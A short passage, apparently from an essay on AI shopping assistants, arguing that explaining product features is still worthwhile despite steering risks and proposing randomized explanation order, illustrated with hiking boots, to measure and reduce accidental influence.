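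The objection is a good reason to restrict who sets the assistant's objective and to require the assistant to disclose commercial interests. It is a weaker reason to stop explaining things, since a hiker who never hears about lug depth may choose by colour or be influenced instead by whatever the shop displays most prominently.

Designers can measure accidental steering by randomizing the order of explanations. If 70% of hikers who hear about tread depth first buy deep-treaded boots, compared with 40% of those who hear about weight first, the order determined the choice for at least 30% of hikers. The assistant could then explain both features before asking for a preference, and check whether the gap shrinks.
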